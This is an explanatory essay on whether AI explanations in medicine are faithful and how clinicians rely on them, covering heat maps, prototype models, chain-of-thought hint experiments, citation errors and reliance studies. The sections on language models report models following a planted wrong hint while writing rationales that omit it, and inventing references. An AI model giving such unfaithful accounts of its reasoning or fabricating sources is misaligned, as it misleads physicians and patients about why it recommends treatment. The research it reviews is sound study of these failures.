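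A saliency map shows which parts of an image the output was sensitive to, but not what the model detected there. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, objects that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". In her example, a photograph of a husky produces much the same map for the evidence that it is a "husky" as for the evidence that it is a "flute". Cinà and colleagues imagine a map that highlights an area in which a doctor recognises a kidney. A single pixel has no meaning of its own, so the doctor cannot tell whether the model has also detected the kidney or is responding to something else in the same place.

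In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised a simple test of faithfulness. They replaced a trained model's parameters with random numbers, which made its outputs worthless, and then produced the heat maps again. A faithful map should have changed beyond recognition. Some types did, but others barely changed. They still traced the outlines of the object in the picture, which made them plausible because people expect to see colour there. Hatherley and colleagues cite this work as support for the critics, since it shows that a post hoc method can give a reassuring explanation of a model that has learned nothing.

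Other researchers have checked whether heat maps highlight the diseased area. Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which the maps were worse at locating abnormalities than networks built for that purpose. A map that misses the tumour may be unfaithful, but the model may also have reached the right answer from something else in the image, in which case a faithful map should miss the tumour. Conversely, a map that covers the tumour would be unfaithful if the model had relied on a marker in the corner. Agreement with a radiologist's outline is therefore evidence of plausibility, but it is evidence of faithfulness only if somebody has established by other means what the model uses.

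Hospitals would like heat maps to reveal when a model relies on an accidental pattern, such as the marker in the corner. Adebayo's group later found that post hoc explanations may fail to do this when nobody knows in advance which pattern to look for, and a clinician looking at a single scan usually doesn't know.

### Similar past cases

Doctors often reason from patients they remember, and some models can present their results in a similar way. Nicolson and colleagues adapted one to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They compare its explanation to a clinician saying that the foetus is 30 weeks old because "it looks like a 30-week foetus I have seen before".

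During training, the model selects 65 small parts of the training images to serve as prototypes. For a new scan, it measures how closely some part of the image resembles each prototype. Each resemblance counts for or against each of 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide, with a weight also learned in training. The model adds up the weighted resemblances and picks the range with the highest total. It then shows the clinician the prototypes that counted most, with the matching areas marked on both images.

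These comparisons are steps in the calculation, unlike a heat map produced afterwards, so the explanation is faithful in an important respect. But it is incomplete, because reviewing 65 comparisons for every scan would be impractical. The researchers removed the weaker weights and retrained the model slightly. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the reasoning on average, up from 42%.

The opaque part is how the model judges resemblance. A deep neural network converts each patch of image into a list of numbers, and two patches count as alike if their lists are close, even if they look different to a person. One clinician in the study complained that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image", and that the model sometimes compared the back of the skull and sometimes the front. Another did not understand why some comparisons came from foetuses of completely different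 ages. These explanations were largely faithful but not plausible, the reverse of the heat maps that survived Adebayo's test. The clinicians could not tell whether the model had found a real sign of age that people miss or was matching noise.

Even so, similar cases let a physician inspect some of the training data, which no success rate can do. The prostate patient's physician could make little of 40,000 anonymous men, but she could examine four of them. She might notice that the closest match was 20 years younger than her patient, or that his scan came from a type of machine her hospital has never owned. She would also partly see which patients the model treats as similar, which a score alone had hidden. She would have to avoid treating the four as a sample, because if the cancer spread in three of them, that would not make her patient's risk 75%. A hospital would also need permission to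 show other people's records, and Cinà and colleagues warn more generally that explanations can reveal whether a particular person was in the training data.

There is some evidence that clinicians do better with examples than with heat maps, but in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) call the research methodologically fragile.

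### Written reasons from language models

A patient who asks a chatbot why it recommends surgery will get something much closer to what he wanted, a few clear paragraphs about his tumour, his age and his options. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If x is the patient's question, the probability of a whole answer t₁, t₂, …, tₘ is the product of the separate steps:

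P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁).

A language model generates a recommendation for surgery and the reason for it by the same process, and no step checks the reason against whatever produced the recommendation. *Trust, truth and transparency*, an article on AI-generated information about surgery, observes that this design favours linguistic plausibility over factual accuracy. The same problem affects what a model writes about itself, because a typical medical reason for surgery is a likely continuation of the text whether or not it played any part in the recommendation.

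If a model gives its recommendation first, the reasons it writes afterward cannot have influenced that recommendation. Developers therefore often have models write out their reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. The model then bases its answer on text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

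### Planting a hint

One kind of experiment adds a cue that should not affect the answer, then checks whether the answer changes and whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. In one version, Miles Turpin and colleagues, who made the method well known in 2023, gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always the first. This made the models more likely to choose the first option in new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

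In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Newer models have since replaced these three, which were the latest public versions at the time. In one condition, the researchers added a line stating that a wrong option was correct.

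| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

All three models answered at least 86% of the questions correctly without the hint but usually gave the wrong answer with it. Two of them almost always gave a medical rationale that left out the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but followed it as often as the others did. An automatic text filter was used to find these mentions and may have missed some subtle ones.

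Questions rarely contain a blunt false statement, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat one as information from the user. But medical records contain many suggestions. If a referral letter describes a man as "likely to need surgery", a language model could repeat that opinion and give new reasons for it. His physician might then take the model's answer as independent support for a view that came from a colleague or from herself.

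Older findings do not always carry over to newer models. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of Turpin's test in which the correct answer was always the second option in the examples. When the second option was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but omitting a cue is a sign of unfaithfulness only if the cue had an effect, and position had hardly any.

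Some researchers think that even then the inference is too quick. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a paper cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, because any short account leaves things out without necessarily being false. In the hint experiment, though, the written reasoning left out the hint that had changed the answer. A physician reading it would not have known why the model chose a wrong option that it usually avoided without the hint.

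### Removing or changing the evidence

The opposite test removes a detail that the explanation cites. If the answer stays the same, that detail may not have mattered. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 licensing-style questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

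One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini predicted low parathyroid hormone, a feature of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome, and cited her facial features and heart defect. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial features, but changed to a sign of a blocked bowel when they removed the heart defect. They concluded that the model had relied on the heart defect and not on the facial features it also cited.

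The test is less conclusive than it sounds. A doctor with five good reasons for a diagnosis would stick to it if any one of them disappeared, but that wouldn't mean she had invented them. The study's most striking result was that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models use shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. Redundant clues could also explain the result, because questions that models get right tend to be easy, and easy questions often contain several clues that each point to the answer. A changed answer doesn't prove that the model relied on the cited concept either, since GPT-4o-mini also switched its diagnosis of the newborn after a rewording that was supposed to keep every clinical detail.

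Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test and found that blacking out a quoted piece of evidence changed the answer only about 10% of the time. They acknowledge that removing one item at a time gives a lower bound on how much the evidence matters.

Bolla and colleagues' comparison between models is harder to dismiss. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 9% on average. The overlap could be low because the models used different words for the same idea, or because a question with many clues can support several good lists. Still, a physician who asked two chatbots for a second opinion and received matching answers could easily assume, wrongly, that they had reasoned the same way.

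Changing a detail avoids some of the problems of deleting one, because the new detail should show up in the reasoning. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions by reversing a severity, negating a finding or changing a patient's age or sex. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote its reasoning about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits produced neither a mention of the new detail nor a different answer.

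Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. Some omissions are also acceptable, since a doctor need not mention a patient's sex if it has no bearing on the case. The mountain sickness example is worse than an omission because the reasoning describes a question that nobody had asked. Accuracy did not change when the written steps were corrupted or when the models were told to answer without any reasoning, which suggests that the written reasoning contributed little to the answers. However, most of these models were small, and the researchers could not see the reasoning of the three commercial ones.

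*Walk the Talk?* (2025) estimated how much each clinical detail in a question affected a model's answers and compared that with how often the model's explanations cited the detail. In one case, the patient's mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other detail, but its explanations never mentioned it. Mental state is a valid medical reason, and a physician who knew how much it had influenced the answer could have examined the patient again. The explanation directed her to other details instead.

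Reading the explanation more carefully would not have helped her, because an explanation can consist entirely of true medical statements and still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer. In another part of Afolabi and colleagues' study, five physicians reviewed the same three commercial models' answers to 30 questions from the public and flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings.

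### Whether the sources exist and support the claims

A physician may care less about what went on inside the model if it cites a guideline or a trial. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three things she would need to know about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the decision at hand.

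A language model working from memory produces a reference the way it produces any other text, so it can combine a likely author, journal and title into a citation for a paper that nobody wrote. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references on the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions. More than half contained an error, and more than a quarter matched no real publication. Wholly invented sources, including randomized trials that never took place, made up 27% of the references from GPT and 50% of those from Grok. Many looked complete, and only a database search could expose them.

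How often a model's citations are accurate depends on the subject and the kind of source. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* found that about 62% of GPT-5.0's citations of journal articles checked out in full under one set of conditions, compared with 36% of its citations of books. In a small study of eight models and 17 claims about medical causes, *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models were often poor at supplying valid articles and also poor at rejecting claims that the evidence did not support. This combination is dangerous for a patient who asks a leading question, because the model may agree with an unsupported claim and cite invalid articles for it.

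Retrieval-augmented generation is a partial remedy. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how the software divides trusted documents into short passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the model with the question. The sources then exist, but the answer can still contradict or go beyond them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes an evaluation, SourceCheckup, which found that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval.

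*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support their claims with word-for-word quotations from a set of clinical guidelines. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, and a second language model, which the researchers had compared with human judges, checked whether it supported the claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 24.9% of the time, largely because it misquoted. The newer Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but often included too little of the passage to support the whole claim. That is still an improvement for the physician, because she can find the passage in the guideline and read on.

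An explanation can cite a guideline correctly without reflecting why the model made its recommendation. The prostate system might recommend surgery because of a quirk in the patient's record, then accurately quote a guideline that supports surgery for similar tumours. The quotation gives the physician a possible justification, but the model might have given the same advice even if the guideline had been different.

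### The case against imitations

In a 2021 *Science* paper, Boris Babic and colleagues, including Cohen, set out the best-known argument against post hoc explanation. An opaque model produces the output, and a second, simpler procedure then tries to reproduce the relation between the model's inputs and outputs. The physician sees only the second procedure, so even if she understands it, she understands only an imitation of the model. Hatherley and colleagues report that Babic's group calls this "ersatz" understanding and a "fool's gold".

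LIME, a popular alternative to SHAP, explains an opaque model by imitating it. It makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose the model rates a 72-year-old man as high-risk because of his PSA, but the formula reaches the same rating from his age, since older men tend to have higher PSA. The physician reads that age was the reason. If the laboratory then corrects his PSA result to a lower value, she will see no need to reconsider, although the model would now rate him low-risk.

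The objection does not apply equally to every method. A SHAP score summarises the model's own outputs, including some for patients who do not exist, so it does not depend on a separate formula agreeing with the model. The prototypes in the ultrasound model are part of its calculation. The objection applies more strongly to a chatbot's written reasons than to LIME, because LIME fits its formula to the model's behaviour and ordinary text generation involves no such fitting. Cinà and colleagues note that different methods can also give inconsistent explanations of the same output. A physician who sees only one explanation cannot tell whether another method would have given a different one.

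Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong in some respect. If one were completely faithful, she writes, "the explanation would equal the original model", and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong for 10% of patients, a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient is among them. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises using interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

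Rudin argues that simple models are often no less accurate than opaque ones, at least where the data consist of meaningful items such as age and blood pressure. In an example that Cinà and colleagues cite, a team that included Rudin built a simple model to predict strokes. It matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as easy to read as the scoring charts doctors already used. Cinà and colleagues defend explanation methods for opaque models, but they too say that developers should prefer a simple model whenever possible.

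An interpretable model cannot always replace a deep network, because no short list of rules reads a scan as well. The prototype model, first developed by Rudin's own group, is one attempt to overcome this limitation. However, clinicians' puzzled comments about it show that a model can be interpretable by design without making sense to the people who use it. An interpretable model also does not necessarily justify its recommendations, as the old digitalis program showed.

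### The defence of post hoc explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations do not reproduce a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still be useful. People rely on explanations from human experts, who often cannot report how they reached a judgement either, and scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false. In their view, a physician needs a functional understanding of the system, meaning a grasp of how it behaves, and an approximation can provide this. They cite one experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed, and another in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with heat maps.

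They add that a hospital can combine an explanation with what other authors call institutional explanations, meaning information about who designed the system, what choices they made and what they did to avoid bias. It can also show several explanations together, so that a misleading one stands out.

This is a good reply to Rudin's claim that anything short of complete faithfulness is wrong. A street map leaves out most of the city but can still be accurate about the streets. The comparison with human experts is weaker. When a colleague gives a doubtful reason for operating, the physician can ask what would change his mind, and she may know from experience when to discount what he says. People are also practiced at spotting each other's excuses, but they have very little experience with software that writes fluently about any case it is given.

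Functional understanding still requires faithfulness, because an explanation that lets a physician predict the model's behaviour must be faithful to that behaviour, even if it leaves out details of the mechanism. Many explanations do not meet this requirement. The two models in the earlier table had identical feature scores but responded differently when the PSA result was missing. When language models left the hint out of their explanations, readers could not predict from those explanations that removing it would change the answer.

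The physician can answer some questions without an explanation method. To find out whether the recommendation depends on the man's PSA, she can enter a lower value and run the system again. The result is faithful to the model because it is the model's own output, although the altered record may describe a patient unlike any the model has learned from. She cannot use this test to determine whether the PSA result should have affected the recommendation, because that is a medical question.

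## How clinicians respond to poor explanations

In a field study published in 2022, Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who had AI tools for assessing breast cancer, assessing lung cancer and estimating bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first reading without explaining why, which left the radiologists less certain than before. In one department, the radiologists worked out how the tool's findings related to what they could see themselves, and they regularly took its results into account. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and they made their final decisions without using the results.

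*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, warns of automation bias and algorithmic aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, and algorithmic aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm. In principle, an explanation could reduce both by giving clinicians grounds to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

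### Rejecting good advice

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. It also cites hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, so the software made no difference to patients.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a more controlled example. Researchers gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let a random subset consult the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which physicians had access to GPT-4 gave those with access a median score of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

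GPT-4 was much better than the physicians at this task, but they gained almost nothing from using it. The researchers suggested that some had asked it poor questions, while others had stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, though the trial did not test these possibilities. A better explanation might have persuaded a physician who was dismissing the right answer, but it could not have helped one whose questions never produced that answer. GPT-4 also gives reasons when asked, so a lack of explanations was probably not the obstacle.

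Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images. In one test they describe, 45 physicians doing emergency work saw an accurate model's readings of chest X-rays, with heat maps, while treating patients with suspected Covid-19. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may already have agreed with the model about most patients, but where they disagreed, the heat maps did not change their minds.

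Rejecting advice can also be the right decision. In most of the relevant studies that Jackson and colleagues found, experts trusted AI less than other clinicians did, and in two studies experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. An expert who is usually right has less to gain from a second opinion, but rejecting it can still harm the occasional patient about whom the expert is wrong and the software is right.

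### Accepting bad advice

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the opposite failure in 2023, in an experiment that Sánchez describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

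| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are very large, but they do not show what would happen in a clinic. Sánchez notes that nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and that no patient depended on the answers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also reports that the baseline score of about 80% came from radiologists who had correct suggestions. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the loss of good advice, and the figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice.

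*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, included that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the software marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none. Inexperienced readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers, because each group was so small and the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were still badly misled.

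Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. Explanations attached to warnings cannot help in such cases, because the software gives no warning.

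Opacity cannot be the only cause of these errors. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and told them it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Physicians with general knowledge of AI are also susceptible to wrong advice. In a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, some received unaltered suggestions from a language model, and others received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Those who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Because every participant had been trained, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

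### Measuring appropriate reliance

To find out whether explanations reduce either failure, researchers need a measure of reliance that distinguishes good advice from bad. Nicolson and colleagues, whose model estimated the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image, used two measures. The first, called weight of advice, shows how far someone moves towards the model's answer:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate).

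Suppose a sonographer first estimates a gestational age of 24 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 28 and settles on 27. Her weight of advice is 0.75, because she moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. It would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the model's.

The second measure takes into account the foetus's true age, which determines whether she was wise to change her estimate. If the foetus was 29 weeks old, the model's estimate was closer than hers, so moving towards it was appropriate reliance. If the foetus was 23 weeks old, her estimate was closer, so moving was over-reliance. Staying at 24 weeks when the true age was 29 would have been under-reliance.

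This measure depends on hindsight, because the sonographer does not know the true age when she decides. She could also score well without being able to tell good advice from bad. If the model is closer than she is for 80% of patients and she always moves towards it, her reliance will count as appropriate 80% of the time. Two of the ten clinicians in the study agreed with the model on every image, both with and without explanations.

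It is therefore important to look separately at how people respond to right and wrong advice. In an invented example, a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. A physician follows 70% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones, so she accepts 56 right and 14 wrong. An explanation that only made her more willing to agree might raise both rates to 90%, or 72 right and 18 wrong. Her overall accuracy could improve, but she would also make four more of the system's mistakes. An explanation that helped her catch errors might lead her to accept 72 right recommendations and only 6 wrong ones.

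A study that reports only average accuracy may not distinguish these two explanations. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 13 separated their results by whether the advice was correct.

### Heat maps that exposed the error

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published one of the largest experiments to make this separation. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician saw written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

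The clinicians then saw six cases with a model's ratings. Three of the cases were rated by a reasonably accurate model and three by models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model.

| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
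|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps made a difference of about two points, which could easily be due to chance. The margin of error includes a benefit of up to seven points, but even that would not have made up for the harm.

A busy clinician can miss a model's error even when the explanation is faithful enough to reveal it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps showed the model using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this, a clinician would have had to notice that the colour lay over bone, realise that the model was treating bone as a sign of age, and conclude that its rating was poor evidence about the lungs. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand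 both the explanation and what it is communicating.

The experiment was limited because the clinicians answered a survey about written cases instead of treating patients, and each saw only three biased ratings. A clinician who used the same flawed model for months might notice that it overdiagnosed pneumonia in the elderly, or might just as easily get used to the error.

Other studies also found that explanations helped clinicians little or made them perform worse. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps, so almost all the improvement came from the predictions. When the explanations led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did best with the simplest version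 of the AI and did worse as researchers added more detail to the explanations.

### Similar cases that helped some clinicians and hindered others

Nicolson and colleagues tested whether clinicians did better when the ultrasound model also explained its estimates by showing them similar past cases. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of the foetus in 65 images, in three rounds at least a day apart. In the first round they worked alone, in the second they saw the model's estimates, and in the third they also saw the explanations.

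The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone and 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimates. With explanations it was 14.3 days, but the further drop was not statistically significant. The share of images on which they relied on the model appropriately rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, also not significantly. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. When they had explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance.

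Nicolson and colleagues had expected the explanations to increase trust, but average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, again too small a change to be sure of. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their own estimates. Their willingness to use such software in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 over the whole study.

Individual clinicians differed widely from these averages. One agreed with the model on 49% of images when it gave no explanations and 98% when it did, and their average error fell by about seven days. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by more than four days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did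 not predict who they would be, so a hospital could not have selected them in advance.

With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging gestational age by eye. Since everyone went through the rounds in the same order, practice could account for some of the improvement in the last round.

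### Why step-by-step reasons did better than ranked lists

Written reasons might be easier to use than coloured images because clinicians already argue about cases in words. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

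| Output | GPT-4's top diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Agreement with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreement when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the table cover outputs whose explanations were correct and outputs whose explanations contained errors.

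The 12.2-point gain is the best result for explanations in any of these experiments. Spitzer and colleagues attribute it to radiologists being able to check the reasoning, follow it when it was sound and override it when it was not. However, part of the gain may have come from better answers. Asking a language model to reason in steps can change its conclusion, and here it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more case out of 20. Radiologists who copied every answer without reading the reasons would have scored five points higher with this output than with the single diagnosis. The actual difference between the groups given these two outputs was 7.2 points.

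The researchers tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. But when they looked only at cases in which all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant advantage. The second test leaves out the cases where the outputs differed most, so it is less likely to detect an effect. It is therefore unclear how much the reasons themselves contributed.

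The results in the table also make it doubtful that step-by-step reasons helped radiologists catch mistakes. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw the reasons, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. The reasons look protective only in comparison with the ranked list. Errors in the explanation also had little effect. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 94% of the time if the reasoning was flawed and 91% if it was sound. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis for themselves and paid little attention to the reasoning.

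Ranked lists are a standard tool in medicine, meant to stop doctors from settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may have the opposite effect because it looks complete. A radiologist who sees five possibilities may choose among them and forget to ask what is missing, whereas one who sees a single flawed line of reasoning is free to think of something else. Older research on diagrams of possible causes supports this, since people tend to overlook causes that a diagram leaves out.

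Another possibility is that the mistakes in the lists were more tempting. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it produced a list and in four when it reasoned in steps, so the agreement figures come from different sets of errors. The study also counted any matching diagnosis as agreement, so a match does not show that the list misled the radiologist, who might have made the same mistake unaided.

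GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those given step-by-step reasons. Even the most successful group was therefore still rejecting good advice or missing what it offered.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians answered first without AI, again after seeing the model's list of ten diagnoses, and a third time after seeing its step-by-step reasoning. Less experienced physicians became more accurate, but specialists did not improve significantly. When the model had missed the correct diagnosis, the physicians often failed to improve or did worse. Because everyone saw the list before the reasoning, the experiment cannot show whether the reasoning would have worked better alone.

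### Systems that show their searches and calculations

Newer, agentic systems can automatically use tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, and show the physician what each tool returned as well as written reasons. This could be an advantage, since a physician can check a retrieved guideline more easily than a model's account of its reasoning.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a young woman with poorly controlled asthma and a dangerously fast heartbeat. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it looked up whether adenosine was safe for someone with asthma, found a guideline that warned against it, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician who read this would learn the medical reason for the change and where to confirm it, which is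 close to a justification.

Three physicians compared outputs on 315 cases. They preferred the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 with tools on 84% of cases, and the reason they gave most often was that it cited literature and guidelines. They also ranked the final answers of three systems by how willing they would be to adopt them, placing o3 with tools first on 49% of cases, o3 without tools on 32%, and the older GPT-4o on 19%.

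Only 35% of the agentic system's answers were correct. When it was wrong, physicians ranked it first 23.9% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the version without tools. Yan and colleagues did not test this difference separately, and with only 200 to 250 wrong answers from each version, the difference could easily be due to chance. Showing the steps made physicians like the system more but did not clearly make them better at spotting its mistakes.

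The study's other result is less impressive than it looks. The physicians failed to rank a correct answer first only 4.6% of the time when it came from the agentic system, but 52.9% of the time when it came from the version without tools. The researchers count these cases as aversion to AI. But only one answer could come first, so if both versions were right and the physician preferred the better-documented answer, the other would still count as a case of aversion. Ranking an answer first among three is also different from giving a patient the drug it recommends.

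The physicians rejected the agentic system's reasoning in 50 cases, mostly because it was circular or misapplied the evidence the system had found. They ranked the system's answer first in only one of those cases. This is encouraging because it suggests that they used the reasoning to judge the answer. The study does not report how many of the 50 answers were wrong.

### What higher trust means

Explanations often make clinicians trust AI more. Of the 33 imaging studies that measured trust or confidence directly, Ud Din and colleagues classify 24 as showing an increase. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two had positive results, two had negative results, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

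Jackson and colleagues found a much less consistent effect on trust. Explanations increased trust or related attitudes in four of the ten studies that examined them, reduced them in three and made no difference in three. Explanations improved accuracy in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two.

The two reviews probably differ because they included different kinds of studies. Jackson and colleagues required at least 30 clinicians and a measured effect of some factor, such as an explanation. In the imaging review, the median study had ten clinicians, and 20 studies had no formal comparison. If a doctor rates a heat map four out of five for trustworthiness, that does not show she would have trusted the model less without it. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of their studies as having a high risk of bias. The figure of 24 out of 33 is therefore better evidence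 that clinicians tend to like explanations than that explanations increase trust.

Even a real increase in trust would not necessarily be good, because clinicians may also trust wrong advice more. In one small study that Ud Din and colleagues cite, clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time, even on cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. In three of the studies in Jackson's review, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong recommendations.

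By the same reasoning, a fall in trust can be a good result. In two other studies in that review, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong. A questionnaire that measured only general trust could have counted this as a failure of the explanation.

Clinicians cannot always tell whether an explanation helped them, so asking them is not enough. In one study, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood explanations better than they did. The ten clinicians in the ultrasound study were better judges, since those who called the explanations helpful generally improved, but researchers cannot assume that others will judge as well. They also need to test how clinicians respond when the system is wrong, using cases where the researchers already know it is.

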